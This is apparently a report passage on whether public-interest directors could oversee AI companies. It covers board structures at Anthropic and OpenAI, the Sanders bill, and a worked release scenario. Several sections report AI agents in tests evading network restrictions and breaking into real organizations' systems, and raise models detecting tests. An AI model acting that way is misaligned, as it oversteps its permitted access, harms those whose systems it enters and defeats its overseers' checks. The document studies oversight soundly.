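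At its worst, political influence was corruption. Paul Silvester, Connecticut's treasurer, had a business degree and had worked as an investment banker, but he took bribes to steer pension money to private equity funds. One of these investments, for $27.5 million, returned 8 cents on the dollar.

Politicians could defend some local investments as creating jobs, a public benefit that investment returns don't measure. However, boards with more officials also did worse on investments outside their states. Poor returns are unlikely to have caused the boards' makeup, since most states had fixed it by law long before private equity became popular. Texas, for instance, set the makeup of its teachers' fund board in 1974. Andonov and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared funds within a single state.

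For anyone designing a public seat, this is mainly a warning about who appoints the director. If a governor gives a seat on Calder's board to a political ally, the ally may stand up to the chief executive and still press for a new terminal in a marginal district. Rules that keep managers out of the selection would not prevent that.

### Public members of licensing boards

Public members sit beside industry insiders on the state boards that license American occupations, from medicine to hairdressing. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, studied all 1,790 of these boards, which regulate nearly a third of American workers. Although the boards are regulators rather than company boards, their public members are similarly outnumbered by people who know the business better. Roughly 85 percent of the boards must by law give a majority of seats to license holders, according to the Cato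 Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*.

Many public seats on licensing boards are empty. Slivinski (2022) found in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that industry members can easily outvote the public members. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which published the report, adds that boards can often hold a valid meeting with no public member present, and that some public seats stay empty for years. In Wisconsin, where a 1975 law requires public members, at least 27 boards and councils had none, according to the Badger Institute's *Absence and Violation*. These organizations favor looser licensing rules, but the vacancies they report are easy to check.

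Good counts of public members' attendance and votes are much harder to find. Without such counts, nobody can say whether insiders win public members over, outvote them, or don't need to do either because the public members are absent.

In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2009) followed 65 medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and compared each board with itself as its makeup changed. A larger share of public members had no significant effect on how often a board disciplined doctors. One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors raised the number of disciplinary actions by about 4 percent. Boards that gained the power to decide cases without consulting another part of the state government took about 23 percent more actions.

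No medical board in the study had a public majority, and on most of them public members held between 10 and 30 percent of the seats, so we can infer little from the findings about what a majority would do. Law and Hansen mention an older study in which Dolan and Urban did find more discipline on boards with more public participation. That study used data from 1960 to 1977, when boards rarely disciplined anyone, and did not follow changes within each board. A board that disciplines more doctors may also not be better, though the usual complaint in this period was that boards disciplined too few.

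Evidence from hairdressing boards weakly suggests the opposite. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) reports that the eight boards most dominated by the industry require 50 more days of training than the national average, which protects existing hairdressers from competition. But powerful hairdressing lobbies may secure both friendly boards and strict requirements, without one causing the other.

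Public members may also lack the knowledge to challenge insiders. Wojcieszak (2021) found that more than half of the public members on state medical boards had no measurable medical background, even in patient safety.

### What seems to keep directors independent

Reformers usually recommend five protections: outside appointment, staff, a clear task, several public directors instead of one, and a fixed single term. The evidence is strongest for outside appointment. Coles and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the chief executive influences the selection of directors, and found that this influence was associated with weaker oversight. The results from the rescued banks are consistent with that finding. The pension funds show a limit of outside appointment, which is that the appointers can have interests of their own.

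Researchers have tested the value of staff on medical boards, but those staff worked for the whole board, not for its public members. *Powerful Independent Directors* offers indirect support for giving public directors their own staff. It found that a company's value fell significantly when a well-connected independent director died suddenly, but not when other independent directors did. The study suggests that well-connected directors have better information, more credibility when they challenge managers, or both. A public director without such a network would therefore have a greater need for staff.

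The case for giving directors a clear task still rests more on argument than on evidence. The Treasury's directors had a clear task and seem to have done well, but they were also appointed from outside and backed by a government, and no study separates the effects of the three. A clear task is also not enough by itself. Pension trustees are supposed to invest for the benefit of members and taxpayers, but many officials apparently had other aims.

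The best evidence on whether the number of outside directors matters comes from ordinary independent directors. Boards monitored the chief executive more closely when a larger share of their independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office. Worker directors also seem to achieve more when they hold more seats. Nobody has tested whether adding a second or third public director makes the others harder to win over, though it is plausible that directors find it easier to object when they are not alone.

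A fixed single term is the least tested of the five. In theory, it removes the hope of reappointment and gives directors less time to form friendships that make them lenient. *Zombie Board* found that a company's value tends to rise with its directors' average length of service and then fall, which is consistent with directors first learning the job and later becoming too comfortable. That supports a term of moderate length, but it doesn't show that one long term is better than two short ones. A director who can't be reappointed may also start looking sooner for the next job, which the company or one of its suppliers could offer. Banning such jobs for a few years after the term would reduce the temptation but would also deter some good candidates.

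## Who sits on AI company boards and what has been proposed

Two of the companies that develop the most capable AI models already let an outside body appoint directors. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Both bodies exist to protect the public's interest in AI, so their appointees are roughly public-interest directors, although no government picks them and the public has no vote.

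### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but ordinary shareholders could still vote them out for doing so. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement meant to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages. The trust can now elect four of the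 seven directors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the votes between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
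| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Only the A and N shares carry a financial stake. The founders' F share normally decides who fills the three seats that the trust does not control. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the F share follows the Class A votes if most of the founders can't agree. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

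The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but its control over one of those seats is limited. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one "designated" director and send the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. So the trust freely chooses three directors, the founders choose three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

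Vacancies have weakened the trust too. It had filled all four of its seats by April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three trust-elected directors: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, who is the chief executive, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. For at least five months, then, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three.

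The trust also had a vacancy in October. Its four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a ban on trustees joining the company within a few years of leaving the trust would have prevented his move.

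Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped select the first group. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said this might preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, though Anthropic lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise it wants.

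According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. They influence it by choosing directors and giving advice, and Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque. The agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October, as loops complained.

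### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now, and it still lost a dispute with its chief executive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which capped investors' returns and remained under the full control of the nonprofit's board. Microsoft committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.

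By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day.

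Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, while the board looked for a successor and chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

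Late on November 21 the directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. A law firm's review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. It also found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

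The directors were willing to act and had the votes. Their access to information was poor; Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But they were defeated because the staff could leave and had an offer of jobs from a company with money and computing power. A board that dismisses a chief executive can't make employees work for the replacement. The grocery chain Market Basket had the same problem in 2014, when employees and customers revolted over the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, and he eventually bought out the relatives who had opposed him.

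A better-prepared board might have won. OpenAI's directors had not prepared their largest investor or the staff, and they never made a public case that employees could weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Market Basket's directors moved more slowly when they dismissed Demoulas again in 2025, and that dismissal held. The dispute at OpenAI wasn't mainly about safety, so it is weak evidence of how staff would react if directors stopped the release of a model and could show that it was dangerous.

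### OpenAI's Foundation and Paul Christiano

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year. They could set conditions because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. Under the resulting memorandum with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group.

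The memorandum also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which, according to Stokel-Walker, can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is more like a golden share than a board seat, since the committee does not have to persuade the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

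When the reorganization took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both jobs "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The safety committee acts as a check only after an internal group has assessed a model's risks and Altman, or someone he designates, has decided whether it is safe enough to release.

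The undertakings gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, with a few weeks left, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the federal government.

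According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a director of the Foundation and a member of its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore hear the company's directors discuss a release and can then vote in the committee on whether to halt it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

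Christiano apparently kept his government job. The announcement calls him a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, though Axios used the past tense. The announcement says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The wide recusal makes sense under federal conflict-of-interest rules, since a rival's test result could also affect OpenAI's finances. But the government loses his help with much of the work he knows best, and he will still know anything he has already learned about rivals' models from testing them.

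Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. But the new director, Paul Christiano, has himself criticized the industry, including OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* quotes his warning that the industry is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano has a government job, but he is not a government-appointed director because OpenAI's Foundation chose him.

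### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes and can choose the whole board. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, and SpaceX, which Musk controls, bought it in February 2026. At all three, the people who choose the directors could replace one who wanted to delay a profitable model.

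### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. The bill would make the federal government half-owner of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI, through a one-time tax paid in newly issued shares.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. To give the government half the company, it must issue 100 new shares and so double the total to 200, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Issuing 50 would give the government only 50 of 150 shares, or a third. After the doubling, an investor with ten shares would own 5 percent of the company instead of 10 percent. The company would receive nothing for the new shares.

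A fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The President would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, lists a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Reason (2026) instead describes two of the seats as reserved for experts on national security and the AI industry, and says commissioners would serve five-year terms. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, so a President could probably dismiss commissioners before their terms ended.

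The commission would also choose people to represent the fund on each company's board, in proportion to its stake. On a board of ten, that means five. If everyone attends, a motion needs six votes to pass, so the five representatives could block any motion by voting together but would need one more director to pass their own. For example, they could stop the board from approving a new data center but could not order more safety testing by themselves. The block would fail if the chair or chief executive had a casting vote to break ties, as the chair of a large German company does. A board of seven can't be split in half, so four representatives would give the government control and three would leave it in the minority.

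Representatives would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company," according to American Action Forum. Shareholders could not hold them, or other directors who agreed to go along with them, liable for doing so. This would remove the main legal objection to public directors, which is that directors owe a duty to the company. But with five goals to weigh, it would be hard to show that a representative had breached the duty to pursue them. A representative could defend releasing a model because the company needs the revenue to stay solvent, or oppose it because it threatens jobs.

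Supporters claim that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Americans must also be able to slow the technology down, and the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. At the $7 trillion Sanders estimates, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American.

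Those payments complicate the safety argument for the commission. If it slowed AI companies down, everyone's payments might shrink, and people would complain to politicians. The industry representatives at Fannie Mae had a similar reason not to question the company's growth.

American Action Forum, which favors free markets, objects that companies would compete for the government's favor instead of for customers, and that other directors might defer to the government's representatives for fear of retribution. It also worries that representatives with the same goals on the boards of rival companies would coordinate those companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to do this, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Reason regards the tax as a seizure of property. Favoritism seems the most serious of these concerns, because the same government would own half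 of each company, regulate it and buy its products.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Neither chamber has passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both do.

### Other proposals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called for the public to be represented on AI companies' boards. The appeal is that a legislature could require a seat or two without the public owning any shares. Someone would still have to decide who appoints these directors and whom they answer to. Bengio's call has not led to legislation.

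A more modest proposal would require every frontier AI company to set up a board committee on safety. Large American banks must already have a risk committee, and Boeing created a safety committee after the second 737 Max crash. Supporters think a committee gives a few directors a clear task and makes it harder for the board to claim later that it wasn't told about a danger. The weakness is that the company usually picks the members. For example, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed to sell shares. The trust had elected both to the board, but neither was a specialist in AI safety. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies to make a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing severe risks. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish how they manage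 such risks but doesn't require a committee.

President Trump has shown interest in federal stakes in AI companies. According to American Action Forum, he shares the view that such stakes could benefit taxpayers and encourage more responsible management, and his administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies in other industries. The government can appoint a director at U.S. Steel, but its stake of roughly 10 percent in Intel came without a board seat. Trump has not set out a plan for board seats at AI companies.

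OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds that would own stakes in AI, and the summary of Sanders's bill cites these suggestions as support. But the passages it quotes are about sharing the money, and neither mentions votes or board seats.

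## Whether public directors could oversee safety at AI companies

*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), by two law professors at the University of Minnesota, suggests that regulators appoint "just one or a few" of an AI company's directors, or send observers. This is a much smaller step than Senator Sanders's bill, and would give the government information and some voice without control. Whether it would make AI safer depends on the same six premises as any other public seat: harm, gap, access, will, power and cost.

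### Which safety decisions reach the board

Leading figures at AI companies accept that AI could do great harm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That figure is a judgment, and a skeptic may put it far lower. But the case for oversight requires only that AI could do serious harm, and AI agents broke into real organizations' computer systems in 2026.

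It is less clear that a board's decisions would cause the harm. A board approves the budget, which includes spending on security. It may also approve changes to the company's safety policy or settle a dispute over a release. Staff make most other safety decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision to release is the last of potentially hundreds, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

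They also describe a case that was never discussed at a release meeting. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A director could hardly have raised the problem in May, because the engineers had not yet recognized it.

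The premise that public directors would fill a gap in oversight is weakest for model releases, because governments already test many models beforehand. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An executive order that June also created a voluntary process for showing the government new models up to 30 days before release.

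The premise is stronger for what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on its procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the OpenAI incident supports it. The best reason to want a public director on a company's board is that the board's authority covers internal use as well as releases.

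### Whether a part-time director could understand the tests

A director has to know what a safety test could have missed and whether the safety team agrees with the managers' account of the test. The director doesn't have to run the test, just as a member of an audit committee doesn't have to count the inventory.

Public directors would find it hard to get reliable information about safety. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the science of testing advanced models isn't settled and that results often come without a statement of how uncertain they are. The people who summarize those results for the board may also depend on the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI handled warnings at the time. The team that tested for dangerous abilities reported to a safety advisory group, which decided whether to send the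 case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group, after consulting the board, and its members had no protection from removal. If the group decided that a risk wasn't real, it could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to such groups, that their members be protected from removal, and that the groups have separate funding and report directly to the board. A public director would need at least that direct reporting, so that the safety team's reports arrive before managers edit them. One or two technical staff and a roughly half-time role, like the one in Christopher Stone's plan, would also help. Otherwise the director would see what executives had rehearsed, as Freddie Mac's outside directors did.

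Public directors may also need security clearances. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A director without a clearance might have to vote on a model without knowing why the government was worried about it. Even if a clearance allowed a director to learn the reason, they might be unable to tell the rest of the board.

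### Whose side a presidential appointee would take

Public directors at AI companies would face the usual pressures to side with management. One of these, the hope of a later job at the company, may be stronger than in other industries, because most people who can judge the safety tests work for AI companies, used to, or might like to.

A presidential appointee would also face pressure from the government, and Anthropic's two disputes with the Trump administration in 2026 suggest how strong that pressure could be. The first was about military use. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses."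 Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk in the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon soon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about whether the administration's blacklisting of Anthropic was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a Washington court then voted two to one to uphold a parallel blacklisting under a different law.

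If a presidential appointee had sat on Anthropic's board that February, the appointee could have argued in good faith that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Another public director could have replied, also in good faith, that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which was Anthropic's position. Their shared role as public directors would not have settled the argument, but the President could probably have dismissed the appointee for siding with Anthropic.

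The other directors would also have worried that the appointee might tell the Pentagon how much the board privately thought it could concede, which would have been very useful to Hegseth. They would probably have moved the discussion to a committee that excluded the appointee, as Delaware law allows.

A board appointee whom both sides trusted might still have helped. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work. The appointee could have checked for such plans, much as outside directors at foreign-owned defense contractors guard military secrets. By late February, though, it may have been impossible to find such a person.

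In the second dispute, over a release, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut off both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak," a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government had lifted the restrictions by July 1, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

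In this case, an appointee could have helped before the order went out by telling officials what the company's tests had found and asking for their evidence. But the officials would have had to be willing to listen. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, wrote in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic." The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, acknowledges that the order may have been legitimate but says the administration's record of punishing its critics makes it hard to trust.

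An appointee who followed the President's wishes would have pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on its models in February and more in June. Someone could sincerely hold both views, since the first concerned the American military and the second foreign access. But a director acting out of loyalty to the President would have voted the same way, and outsiders could not tell which motive was at work. Directors appointed by a trust or a state would face less of this pressure.

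### Votes, rivals and staff

One public director would seldom decide a vote, and at a company such as Meta the founder could replace the whole board. Even a board that was free to delay a product would have to consider its rivals. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that caution at one company does little good if the others go ahead, and that the cautious company may also lose engineers to faster ones. Large spending commitments also discourage delay, because a company that has made them needs new products to sell. The Information estimated that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

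The best argument that a public director would have power is that some insiders already want to slow down. If Amodei and Altman meant what they wrote in September, a public director would sometimes be supporting a chief executive who wanted to resist investors, which is much easier than overruling one. But both also said they could not slow down alone, and a director at one company can't do anything about its competitors.

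Employees could help or hinder a public director. OpenAI's employees forced their board to take Altman back in 2023, but that dispute wasn't mainly about safety. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives." One resignation doesn't show what thousands of employees would do, and many of them own shares. A director who wanted their support would also need a lawful way to tell them about a safety warning.

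### What the seat could cost

Every extra person who sees an AI company's secrets is another target for spies. A director could reduce the risk by reading sensitive papers only at the company's offices, but would then have less time with them. The director's questions would also slow some decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that their proposals might reduce innovation but think a slower path may be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

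If the same official appointed directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those directors could together learn every company's release dates and plans. American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, partly to stop this kind of sharing. Some sharing is useful for safety, though. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. An official who appointed directors at both companies might have spread the warning sooner. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents to a regulator could do the same without public directors.

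The most serious drawback is greater state power over AI. The R Street Institute gives the example of Renault. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker from 15 to almost 20 percent so it could defeat a board proposal and keep double voting rights. The Trump administration has used its special rights at U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. R Street argues that similar influence over an AI company could shape its models' answers, which matters more than where a company makes steel.

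Both examples involve shares or special rights, and a lone director without either would have much less leverage. But that director might speak for a government that also buys the company's products and can block its releases, so colleagues could treat a suggestion as a threat. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that unusual governance may give regulators a false sense of security.

### Two days before a release

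Bexley AI, an invented company, plans to release a new model on Thursday. In 3 of 200 tests, the model got around a network restriction while repairing software. Engineers retrained it, and it has since passed 50 tests in a row. The safety team wants to run 300, which would take two weeks because people have to read the transcripts. Managers want to keep the Thursday date because a rival will release its model next week. Under Bexley's rules, unresolved safety warnings go to the board, which meets on Tuesday. If the rules didn't require this, managers could release the model without asking the board.

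Fifty passes are weak evidence that the retraining worked. If it had achieved nothing and the model still failed 1.5 percent of the time, the model would pass 50 independent tests in a row almost half the time (0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47). It would pass 300 in a row only about 1 percent of the time (0.985³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). Even 300 passes would not be conclusive if the model could detect that it was being tested.

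Nine directors attend: three founders, two investor nominees, one independent director, two directors chosen by a trust and one presidential appointee. A safety nonprofit has sent an observer.

| Who | What they could learn | What they could say | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | The board papers, the safety team's full report and the company's legal advice | Anything relevant | Nothing without four more votes |
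| Presidential appointee | The same, and perhaps the government's own test results | The same, except anything classified | Nothing by vote alone, but a report to officials might lead to an order |
| Trust-appointed director | The same as the independent director | Anything relevant | Nothing alone, though the two trust directors need only three more votes |
| Observer | What the contract allows, until the chair asks the observer to leave | What the chair permits | Nothing |

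The independent director can ask the head of safety to attend and explain why 50 tests aren't enough. The director needs no special authority to do this, but does have to think of it. However, the founders helped choose this director and may decide whether to keep him or her.

The presidential appointee can ask the same question, but has a more powerful option in calling the Commerce Department, which might stop the release, as its June order shut off Fable 5. However, because the government owns no shares in Bexley, the appointee would need a statute or whistleblower law that permits the call. The White House might also want the model released quickly to stay ahead of China.

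The trust's directors are best placed to vote for a delay because neither the founders nor the President can dismiss them for it. They could consult the trust if their agreements allow it, but the trustees can't overrule the board by Thursday. If the chair sends the observer out before the discussion, the nonprofit will learn about the warning only if someone else tells it. Even if the observer stays, they have probably signed a confidentiality agreement.

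If the independent director, the appointee and both trust directors vote to wait, they lose by five votes to four. They would do better to propose something that one founder could accept. Bexley could release the model on Thursday without letting it act on its own, or offer it only to a small group of customers while the tests continue. OpenAI took the limited-customer approach with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the government's request.

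A seven-vote rule like the one imagined for Calder Ferries would help more than changing who appoints directors, because any three directors could delay a release while a safety warning was unresolved. Managers would have a strong incentive to get warnings declared resolved, so the head of safety, not the chief executive, should decide when a warning is resolved.

### Other ways to watch an AI company

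Several alternatives address the same harms without a board seat. The table compares them on the four premises where they differ most.

| Arrangement | Access | Will | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public director | Poor without staff | Depends on the appointer | One vote | Leaks and political influence |
| Resident inspectors | Good, and early | Good if they don't depend on the company | Can warn and publish | Leaks |
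| Outside audits | Good, but mostly periodic | Weaker if the company pays | Can refuse to confirm the company's claims | Fees and staff time |
| FINRA-style body | Good shortly before release | Depends on who funds and runs it | Could block releases if review becomes mandatory | Up to 30 days' delay |
| Licensing | Good shortly before release | Exposed to politics | Can block releases | Delay and favoritism |
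| Protected channels for staff | Very early | Strong in those who speak up | None directly | False alarms and leaks |

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and will publish its assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, but the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give them employee-level access. No law requires either company to continue these arrangements.

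Audits would be more formal. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Auditors would read governance records and interview staff as well as test models. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and a body that audits the auditors.

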